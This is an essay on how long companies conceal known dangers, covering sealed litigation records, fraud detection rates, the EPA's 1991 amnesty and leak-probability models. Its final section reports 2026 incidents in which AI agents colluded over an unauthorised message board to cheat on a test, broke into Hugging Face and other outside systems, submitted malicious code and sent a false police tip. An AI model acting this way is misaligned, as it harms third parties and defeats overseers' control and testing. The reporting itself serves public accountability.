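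Opioids account for much of it. In 2001 West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. Judge Booker Stephens ruled in 2004 that the evidence was strong enough for a jury, but he sealed it, and Purdue settled for $10 million. When Reuters asked him why he had sealed it, he said that "both sides agreed and asked me to seal it" (*How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, 2019). At least 16 other judges let Purdue's papers stay sealed without explaining why. In 2016 Girion and her colleagues, then at the Los Angeles Times, obtained copies and reported that Purdue had sold OxyContin as a 12-hour drug while knowing that it often wore off sooner. In the meantime, 245,000 Americans had died of opioid overdoses, a total that includes deaths from other opioids such as heroin. Purdue maintains that OxyContin is safe and effective for 12-hour dosing and that the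 company gave the FDA everything the agency required.

The trigger defect in the Remington 700 hunting rifle took longer to become public. The company had known about it since the late 1940s, and judges began sealing the evidence in the early 1980s. In 2014 a Missouri judge refused to seal it. Disclosure therefore took about 65 years, slightly longer than for leaded gasoline, and lawyers and judges had the documents for roughly the last 30 of those years. By 2014 people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths.

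### The case for confidentiality

Al Cortese, who lobbied for corporate defendants for many years, told Reuters that a company's files remain private property during a lawsuit. In his view, the public has a right only to watch the trial. Defence lawyers add that a lawsuit is only an accusation. A Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that publicizing unproven claims causes "substantial harm" to the defendant and misleads the public.

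The privacy argument is reasonable for papers that the parties only exchange with each other, many of which prove irrelevant to the dispute. It is much weaker once someone has filed a document to persuade a judge. Judge Richard Story, speaking for the federal courts at the 2019 hearing, said that a judge who seals such a record must set out specific findings even if neither side objects, but he admitted that judges sometimes fail to check.

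The worry about unproven claims also has some merit, since a single memo can mislead people who haven't seen the rest of the file, but it doesn't justify keeping the memo from a regulator. Philip Thomas, a Mississippi lawyer who had received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records, asked to show the FDA 21 documents. Purdue called them trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. Purdue later said the agency already had all or most of them.

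The argument that secrecy lowers the cost of litigation is harder to dismiss. West Virginia's lawyers accepted secrecy because it got them the evidence without a long fight, and plaintiffs' lawyers generally have to put their own client ahead of the public. If companies could not count on confidentiality, they might contest every request for evidence, as the tobacco companies did for decades. Defenders of secrecy could also long cite a 1991 article by the law professor Arthur Miller, who found no data showing that secrecy harmed anyone. Miller told Reuters in 2019 that the news agency's review helped fill that gap, and that he would want judges to explain why they seal anything related to public health.

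Congress has repeatedly considered limiting court secrecy. Senator Herb Kohl's bill to restrict protective orders in cases affecting public safety failed by two votes in 1994. Members introduced versions of it in every later Congress up to 2019, and none passed. In September 2019 Jerrold Nadler, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, said he would try again. Earlier versions of his bill would have let lawyers share safety evidence with regulators despite a protective order. The federal rules committee has since dropped the idea of a national rule on sealing.

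States and a federal regulator have made some changes without Congress. Texas and Florida limit the sealing of health and safety records. In 2016 the car safety regulator, NHTSA, advised judges to write an exception into protective orders so that lawyers could send the agency evidence. The next year it opened an investigation into Goodyear tires on motor homes, partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records.

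## Estimating the concealment that never came out

The sealed evidence that Reuters counted left traces in court records, but a danger sign that nobody outside the company ever suspected appears in no case history or sample of lawsuits. Drawing conclusions about all concealment from the cases that came out is an error called survivorship bias. The seven industrial cases are especially prone to it because the list includes only secrets that came out, so they can show how exposure happened but not how often it happens.

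### How the known cases distort the average

Suppose that half of all corporate secrets last 5 years and half last 40, so the true average is 22.5 years. A hundred companies start hiding a danger in the same year. Ten years later, 50 of the secrets have come out, and a researcher who averages the known cases gets 5 years. That estimate is too low because the data leave out the other 50 secrets, which won't come out for another 30 years.

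If companies keep starting new secrets, the average delay among those that have come out approaches the true average only slowly. Suppose one secret lasting 5 years and one lasting 40 begin every year. After 50 years, 45 short ones and 10 long ones have come out, with an average delay of 11.4 years, about half the true average of 22.5. After a century the average is still only 18.5. Companies are then keeping 5 short secrets and 40 long ones, so anyone who opened all their files that day would find eight long secrets for every short one.

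One remedy is to count only secrets that began long enough ago for a long delay to have ended. In five of the seven industrial cases (tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline, PFOA and Exxon's climate research), the first danger sign is more than 40 years old. Counting only these five raises the median delay to knowledge disclosure slightly, from 38 years to 41. But it also excludes the two short delays, at General Motors and Boeing, which were the evidence that secrets now come out faster.

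This remedy doesn't help with secrets that never come out, perhaps because someone shredded the memo or the last person who understood it died. If a third of secrets last 5 years, a third last 40 and a third last forever, there is no meaningful average delay, but the median is still 40 years.

Fame has the opposite effect, making the average delay look longer than it was. People remember tobacco and asbestos partly because the companies kept quiet for so long. A company that finds a fault in March and announces a recall in April also had a danger sign, but historians rarely write about such cases. Suppose that all 100 secrets in the example have come out, and that historians write about 1 of the 50 short ones and 10 of the 50 long ones. The average delay in the history books is then 37 years instead of 22.5.

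These biases may not cancel out, so the median of 38 years could be too short or too long for danger signs in general. Collecting more famous cases would not show which. A better test would be an event that forced secrets out whether or not they were about to emerge. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came close to being such an event for financial fraud.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

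In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron. The Enron scandal that autumn ruined Andersen's reputation, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at accounts that Andersen had approved. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for the next big scandal. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this added scrutiny to estimate the detection rate, the share of all frauds that anyone discovers.

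They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. The detection rate in normal conditions is then a simple ratio:

*detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught*

For example, suppose 12 per cent of the companies in each group are committing fraud. The extra scrutiny exposes all 12 per cent among Andersen's former clients. If ordinary scrutiny exposes 4 per cent of the other companies, the detection rate is 4 divided by 12, or one third.

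Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have stopped anyone from starting these frauds. The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. The case numbers below are calculated from the study's totals and ratios.

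| Measure of misconduct | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud suits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the top two rows, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other kinds of misconduct. For instance, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for securities fraud because it had not told them it was fixing prices with its rival Christie's, but its accounts were not false. The extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some cases like this.

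Any fraud that the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed makes the estimated detection rate of one third too high. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of their fraud, the true rate is 80 per cent of one third, or about 0.27. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies, which raises the estimate too. One third is therefore best read as an upper estimate, provided that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients.

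### Whether Andersen's clients were worse

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, which is surprising given that Enron was one of them. If they were more fraudulent to begin with, more of them would have been exposed even without extra scrutiny, and the ratio would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and the conviction was overturned on appeal.

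Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups between 1998 and 2000, before the scandal. They used the four measures in the table and two statistical scores that use a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to be manipulating them. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any measure, and they looked slightly better on the two scores. The least reassuring result was that 16.4 per cent of Andersen's clients had corrected accounts, compared with 13.7 per cent of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if it was real, allowing for it would raise the detection rate for this measure from 0.34 to 0.40.

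They then repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's former clients had simply been more dishonest, they should still have been caught more often. The two groups were nearly equal for SEC enforcement, with a ratio of 0.98, and for corrected accounts, with a ratio of 1.12. The ratio for securities suits was 0.63, which might point to a lasting difference, but it rests on only 53 cases. If the scrutiny had merely sped up discoveries that were coming anyway, the other companies should have caught up after 2003, and there is no clear sign that they did.

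Earlier research had found that clients of Andersen's Houston office, in Enron's home city, managed their reported earnings more aggressively than clients of rival firms there. Dyck and colleagues therefore matched Andersen's Texan clients with similar companies, and found no significant difference. They also recalculated the detection rates after leaving out one industry or region at a time. The estimate from corrected accounts stayed between 0.30 and 0.40. The estimate from frauds that auditors exposed is less stable because it depends on seven Andersen clients. It doubles to 0.59 when communications and transport companies are left out.

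In an average year, securities fraud that later came to light was under way at 3.4 per cent of large companies. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 gives a total of about 10 per cent. As in the 2010 study, these are alleged frauds, and a company may correct its accounts without having been dishonest.

Some misconduct goes undetected because outsiders don't know that such a practice exists. Before 2005 hardly anyone knew that companies were backdating executives' stock options, choosing a past date when the share price was low to make the options more valuable. By one estimate that Dyck and colleagues cite, 12 per cent of public companies had directors or chief executives whose options carried suspiciously lucky dates between 1996 and 2005. Robert Bilott had the same difficulty with PFOA.

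### The EPA's amnesty of 1991

In 1991 an EPA programme offered chemical companies reduced penalties for handing over risk studies they should have reported earlier. This is the industry's nearest equivalent to Andersen's collapse, since no similar event has forced chemical companies to open their files all at once. Shapira and Zingales report that companies submitted about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, and take this as a sign of "rampant underreporting".

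The EPA later accused DuPont of breaking the duty to report. *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA officials, explains that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016). The duty required companies to report at once, which the agency later defined as within 30 calendar days (EPA, *Basic Information*).

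The duty to report covers much more than proven dangers. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the notice that set out the amnesty, says reportable information usually does not establish a risk conclusively. Companies were supposed to consider how serious and how likely an effect was, with less weight on exposure for the most serious effects. A significant increase in tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals could be reportable even if the company believed nobody was exposed to the chemical.

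Some companies had been weighing such results against other evidence and deciding not to report them. The EPA said this was wrong. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching old files. The EPA denied changing its interpretation but agreed to lower the penalties temporarily.

A company that signed up by 2 May 1991 had to search its files and submit everything it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the EPA would seek no further penalty for reporting those studies late. The normal maximum penalty was $25,000 a day for each violation, so $6,000 equalled about six hours at that rate, and the charge was the same however long the study had gone unreported. The original deadline for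 submissions was the end of October, but EPA (1991) later allowed extensions for companies with many records to review.

### What a late report means

These terms gave companies a reason to submit doubtful cases. A company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th animal study and could submit any others free, so a cautious lawyer with many borderline results might well have sent them all. Companies also paid by the study, not by the chemical, so several reports could concern the same substance.

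A late report might therefore mean that an executive had buried a cancer result, that a toxicologist had sincerely thought the finding was too weak to report, or that nobody had looked at an old study since the law took effect. The companies' complaint about unclear rules was also plausible. EPA (1991) issued a reporting guide with an index of its past guidance, to supplement the policy statement companies had relied on since 1978.

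The extent of the underreporting depends on how many of the late reports the law required. If the 11,000 late reports were four times the earlier total, companies had previously submitted about 2,750.

| Share of the 11,000 late reports that the law required | Share of required reports that companies had submitted before the amnesty |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| One in ten | 71% |

The bottom row is probably too favorable to the companies, since they agreed that each study they submitted was a violation and paid a penalty for each one. But the number of reports alone isn't enough to settle the question.

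The 20 per cent in the top row could also be too high, because the amnesty did not bring out everything. The EPA forgave only its own penalties, so an injured worker could still sue, and a study in the agency's files might help the worker's case. The companies with the most damaging secrets therefore had the most to lose by taking part. DuPont, for example, could have settled its failure to report the 1981 blood results for $15,000 at most, but apparently did not. The 11,000 reports may thus underrepresent the worst findings.

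Reporting a danger to the EPA also did not necessarily make it public. If a company could justify keeping a chemical's name confidential, it could use a generic description in the public copy of its report. A reader might learn that a substance had caused tumours in rats but not which substance.

The EPA could do little with most of what it received. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in use when it began screening new ones in 1979. It was reviewing about 100 more each year. At that rate, reviewing the more than 16,000 chemicals of potential concern would have taken about 160 years.

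Reports sometimes led to action. Auer and colleagues write that notices in the late 1990s alerted the EPA to PFOS, and that the American manufacturer then agreed to stop making it. That was about twenty years after 3M's experiment on monkeys.

### From fraud and late reports to dangerous products

No one has measured the detection rate for dangerous products, and the one-third figure for fraud is a poor substitute. Fewer outsiders look for hidden dangers than for false accounts, which suggests a lower rate, but injuries can lead investigators to a dangerous product. Sudden injuries do this far more often than injuries that are slow to appear, so there is probably no single detection rate for all hazards.

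If only a third of concealed danger signs came out, there would be two hidden ones for every one we know about. More than half would then never come out, so the median delay to disclosure could not be 38 years or any other finite number.

Multiplying the known deaths by three would still be wrong. A product that injures many people is easier to notice, and lawyers are more willing to pay for a case against its maker, so the exposed cases are probably worse than the hidden ones. Some hidden danger signs must also be false alarms about products that never hurt anyone.

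The amnesty is also only indirect evidence of a manager's chance of being caught, because it shows how many reports companies had failed to make, not how often the EPA caught a company that stayed silent. For DuPont, that chance had to exceed 19 per cent before an incinerator was worth buying.

A regulator could get a better estimate by choosing companies at random, reading their files and checking how many of the danger signs in them were already public. In 1991 the companies volunteered, searched their own files and decided which studies to send.

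## Mathematical models of how long a secret lasts

Nobody has read a random sample of company files, so some writers have tried to calculate how long a secret should last from the number of people who know it. The best-known attempt is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by David Robert Grimes, a physicist then working on cancer research at Oxford. He wanted to show that nobody could have faked the moon landings or suppressed a cure for cancer, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. His formula can also be applied to a secret inside a company.

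### The formula

Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and p the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes assumes that everyone has the same p, that nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's, and that a single leak is enough to expose the secret.

The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The yearly chance of exposure, written φ (phi), is whatever remains:

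*φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

If N stays the same, the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is

*L = 1 − e^(−φt)*

where e is about 2.718. Physicists use the same equation for radioactive decay. It implies that secrets do not age, so one that has lasted fifty years is as likely to come out next year as one that began yesterday.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, at 4.09 in a million. For 1,000 people, φ, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year, is then about 0.4 per cent. The cumulative chance of exposure reaches 5 per cent after some 13 years and 50 per cent only after about 170.

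### Where four in a million comes from

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) spied on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in Alabama. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst went public about unsound forensic tests at the FBI, after writing his superiors hundreds of letters.

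Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out within the time it actually took. The yearly chance of exposure, φ, is then 0.69 divided by that number of years. The yearly chance that any one person leaks the secret, p, can be calculated from φ and the number of people keeping it.

| Secret | People | Years | Yearly chance of exposure (φ) | Leak rate per person (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
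| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 11.6% | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 2.8% | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 11.6% | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used headcounts that were too high. For the NSA he counted the agency's entire staff, and for Tuskegee he counted the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service. Dividing the same risk among more people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them will leak. He then used the lowest of the three rates to avoid underestimating how well conspirators keep secrets.

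Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, φ would still be 11.6 per cent, but p would be a hundred times higher. The three cases are therefore some evidence of how long each organisation kept its secret, but very little evidence of how discreet an individual is.

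This makes the rate misleading when someone applies it to another secret and counts people differently. For the moon landings, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, suggests that only a few hundred could have revealed a hoax. At Grimes's rate, a hoax involving 300 people would reach even odds of exposure after 565 years. But that rate assumes that every NSA employee knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the rate would be higher, and the same formula would give the 300-person hoax even odds of exposure after six years.

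Hagen also disputes Grimes's figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors were withholding a known cure, but they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using the full 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate to 2.6 in a million. Hagen argues that a secret shared by thousands for four decades refutes the whole analysis. It does count against the idea that large conspiracies quickly fail, but it is consistent with the formula, which gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years even at Grimes's original rate.

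### How soon is soon

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure", even though in his model a group of 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its secret for 170 years. His conclusion depends on his choice of 5 per cent as the highest chance of exposure a conspiracy should risk, so a group that has just reached the limit still has a 95 per cent chance of having kept its secret. By that standard, 2,521 people can keep a secret for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century.

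For the alleged hoaxes he used a much stricter test, a 95 per cent chance of exposure. A moon landing hoax would have reached that level in 3.7 years, but a secret kept by 1,000 people would take 734 years. A cover-up of vaccine dangers by 22,000 staff at two public health bodies would take about 35 years. For the vaccine cover-up, the University of Oxford's press release *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016) gave only the figure for a version that included the drug companies, which was 3 years and 2 months.

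Grimes's defence is that real leak rates are probably higher than his. The table shows how much difference that would make.

| Leak rate per person | 1,000 people: 5% chance | 1,000 people: even odds | 1,000 people: 95% chance | 20 people: even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million | 13 years | 170 years | 734 years | 8,470 years |
| Ten times higher | 1.3 years | 17 years | 75 years | 848 years |
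| FBI case, 60 times higher | 3 months | 3 years | 14 years | 142 years |
| A hundred times higher | 2 months | 2 years | 9 years | 85 years |

He is right about 1,000 people at the FBI rate but wrong at the NSA rate. Three cases with guessed headcounts are not enough to show which rate is more typical. The last column matters more for companies, because a worrying rat study may reach only a few chemists, managers and lawyers. Twenty people could probably keep it secret for a working lifetime, even at the highest rate in the table.

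### The correction of March 2016

Three days after the paper came out, Jonathan Jones posted *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* under the name nmrqip (2016). He reported an error in how the paper handled groups that shrink. Grimes had multiplied the current yearly risk by the whole time elapsed, as if the group had always been its present size. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people knew a secret and half of those remaining disappeared every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Jones compared the falling curve to dead patients coming back to life.

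The remedy is to add up each year's risk using the number of people alive in that year. In the example, this gives a chance of exposure that reaches 20 per cent after 14 years and levels off at about 30 per cent. That March, Grimes (2016) accepted the point in *Correction*. His main results did not change because they assumed groups of constant size.

The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so even a billion conspirators would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. That is why several of the largest alleged hoaxes all seem to last a little over three years. Grimes (2021) reused the leak rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, but converted it to a weekly figure and found that 886,640 drug company employees would reach the 95 per cent mark in 45 weeks. With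 a yearly figure, the same people would take 3.1 years. Using N multiplied by p as the rate avoids the problem and gives 44 weeks. For 1,000 people the choice makes almost no difference.

### What the exposed cases leave out

Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* points out that the estimate of p also suffers from survivorship bias, since all three secrets it is based on came out. Grimes acknowledges the problem but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it.

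He may be right about the size of the two errors. Suppose that for every secret like PRISM that came out within six years, nine similar ones did not. The chance of exposure within six years would then be 10 per cent instead of 50. That would cut p to about 15 per cent of its value and raise the 170 years to about 1,100. Counting 300 people at the NSA instead of 30,000 would multiply p by a hundred. But if some kinds of secret never come out, no adjustment to p would make the model fit them.

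### Leaks that expose nothing

During the Second World War, Protestant clergymen in the American South began preaching about the enormous energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Security officers traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Yet most of the public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it in August 1945.

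The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* from AI Frontiers. If the 1,500 cases occurred over about two years, there were roughly 6 leaks per 1,000 people a year, about 1,400 times Grimes's rate. Most were inadvertent, and many of the people involved probably knew little worth leaking. Robbins notes that people gossip far more often than Grimes's rate implies, but gossip rarely exposes a secret. So p has to be the chance of a leak that exposes the secret, which is far lower than the chance that someone talks.

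Hagen notes that in 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also raised the alarm about the agency's surveillance. None of them had as much effect as Snowden, because he brought documents. Whitehurst and Buxtun also complained for years before anyone acted. A DuPont whistleblower without documents would likewise have had only their word against the company's.

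### Whether people leak independently

In the formula, telling another person a secret always makes exposure more likely. An experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, suggests that it can make exposure less likely. One player divided a pot of money among others, only some of whom knew its size. These insiders could pay to tell the rest. When the pot was large, insiders had nothing to gain by telling, and close to 60 per cent did so if nobody else could. The share fell to 20 per cent when a second insider could also speak. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36 per cent, lower than with a single insider. The drop did not occur when speaking up was in the insider's own interest.

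An engineer risking a career has far more to lose than a player in a game with small sums, but the result still casts doubt on multiplying p by a headcount. Leak rates could also rise with an organisation's size. The Noisy Channel's blog post *the secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010), which used the same reasoning without a time element, suggests that employees of large organisations feel less of a stake in their employer's success and so may be more willing to leak.

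Formal models of the decision to speak up are scarce. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a review of whistleblowing, found none and proposed a game that included allies of both the whistleblower and the boss. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models hospital staff who must decide whether to support a colleague's report. Supporting it means giving evidence, which may draw attention to their own part in the problem. If managers reject the report, its supporters also suffer for backing it. Each person therefore has more reason to speak if others are likely to, and a whole department can stay silent even though everyone in it believes the report. Protecting the whistleblower's job does not reduce colleagues' fear of incriminating themselves. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how often this happens.

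### Exposure from outside

The model's most serious gap for industrial secrets is that it includes only leaks by people who share the secret. In the seven industrial cases, no serving employee was the first to expose what the company knew. Merrell Williams came closest, but he worked for an outside law firm. Much of the other information came out through injuries and lawsuits.

The formula can be far off, as it was for DuPont's tap water results. At least eleven officials attended the 1984 meeting. At Grimes's rate, the chance that one of them would expose the secret within 17 years was less than one in a thousand, and even at a hundred times that rate it was only 7 per cent. Other employees also knew, but the Tennants' lawsuit exposed the secret.

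In 2021, Grimes mentioned outside exposure but left it out of his analysis for brevity. He noted that scientific research exposed the harms of tobacco and fossil fuels, though it did not reveal what the companies knew.

The simplest way to fix the model is to add a second yearly chance of exposure that does not depend on how many people know the secret. Suppose outsiders have a 2 per cent chance each year of uncovering it, close to the 1.8 per cent that would give even odds of exposure at 38 years, the median delay to knowledge disclosure. At Grimes's leak rate, a secret known to a thousand people would then have even odds of exposure after 29 years instead of 170, and one known to twenty people after 35 years instead of 8,470. A company that limited the secret to twenty people instead of a thousand would therefore gain only about six years.

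A constant 2 per cent chance of discovery by outsiders would still be unrealistic, because the chance jumps after a sudden disaster and rises only slowly when the harm is latent. It also depends more on surviving documents than on living insiders. In Grimes's models of shrinking groups, members who have died can no longer reveal the secret, but lawyers obtained Sumner Simpson's letters about two decades after his death.

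The two sources of exposure also affect each other. For example, smokers' lawsuits gave Williams access to the tobacco papers. In Ercole's model, the prospect of later exposure gives managers a reason to investigate a report. That reason is weaker the longer exposure is likely to take, because managers discount future consequences. Discounting weakened the threat of lawsuits against DuPont in the same way.

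## How far the industrial delays carry over to AI developers

People who want stricter rules for AI often compare its developers with tobacco and oil companies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that those industries delayed regulation by promoting biased science and then complaining that the evidence was too weak to act on. They quote three calls for more evidence without naming the sources and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI bill.

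The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because honest scientists ask for more evidence in much the same words. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed one call for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the call did not list, but they warn against assuming that everyone who makes such calls is alike.

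The writers they criticise mostly argue about when to regulate, and the quoted passages don't discuss tobacco or oil. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton object to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that the debate about AI's added risks was "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals".

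These objections point to a real difference from tobacco. When Claude Teague wrote his survey for R.J. Reynolds in 1953, smokers were already dying of lung cancer and he could cite studies of them. The AI catastrophe people fear most has not happened, so a developer's files might contain nothing that would settle the argument.

The two camps also overlap. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of the seventeen-signatory call for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and he also helped write the California report that used tobacco and oil to argue for transparency. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI. They don't accept it as a reason to postpone duties to keep records and report incidents, since those duties produce the missing evidence. Much therefore depends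 on whether AI developers already know of danger signs that outsiders don't, and at least one developer did in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents are programs that use an AI model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. In late May 2026, teams at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, saw agents behaving in ways the company had not intended but did not raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July, the dates given in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

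Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Citing that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

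METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings that week with another research group, Redwood Research. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

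| | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| First internal danger sign | Late May 2026, teams notice unintended behaviour |
| First visible harm | 9 to 13 July, attack on Hugging Face |
| Hazard disclosure | 16 July, Hugging Face's announcement |
| Knowledge disclosure | 26 August, OpenAI's technical report |
| Delay to hazard disclosure | About 7 weeks |
| Delay to knowledge disclosure | About 3 months |

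The count could start a little earlier, since CyberScoop reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Even then, the delay before the knowledge was disclosed would be a small fraction of Boeing's 7 years, the shortest delay in the seven industrial cases. But outsiders were again harmed before anyone warned them. The harm was modest, with the agents reaching five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

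OpenAI's case is closer to General Motors' than to the tobacco companies'. At both GM and OpenAI, some employees had seen the problem and the company did not act on it. OpenAI's conduct before the attack looks like a failure to pass information on. Whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards is disputed, and California is suing over it.

### Other incidents, and the ones still undisclosed

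Other developers had similar trouble that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. In July, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reported this in October and said no harm had resulted.

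Also in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In each of these incidents, a model reached outsiders' systems before the public heard about it.

The delays of days to months come only from incidents that companies or testers have disclosed. An incident that began in May 2026 could not yet show a delay of more than about six months. According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most.

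That is close to the one-third detection rate for corporate fraud, though the match is probably a coincidence. OpenAI's share depends on what it counted as a loss of control, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. The count of 80 also excludes any incident that OpenAI failed to notice. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

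### Whether outsiders can find the danger themselves

The victim of a break-in soon knows that something has happened and starts looking for the cause, as happens after a plane crash. Other alleged harms from AI are harder to trace. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) notes that several lawsuits blame ChatGPT for contributing to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Each of these can look like a private tragedy, as GM's crashes did, so the short delay at Hugging Face is a poor guide to how long such harms take to become public.

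Secrecy about unreleased models rules out the kind of independent testing that Clair Patterson and Mark Hood did. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Outsiders such as customers and academics could study it only through the damage it did or at OpenAI's invitation.

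OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood, who spent a total of six days at the company, according to the report as reprinted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. METR took no payment and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. These terms are much better than those the Ethyl Corporation gave the Bureau of Mines in 1924, when Ethyl gained the right to approve the Bureau's manuscripts.

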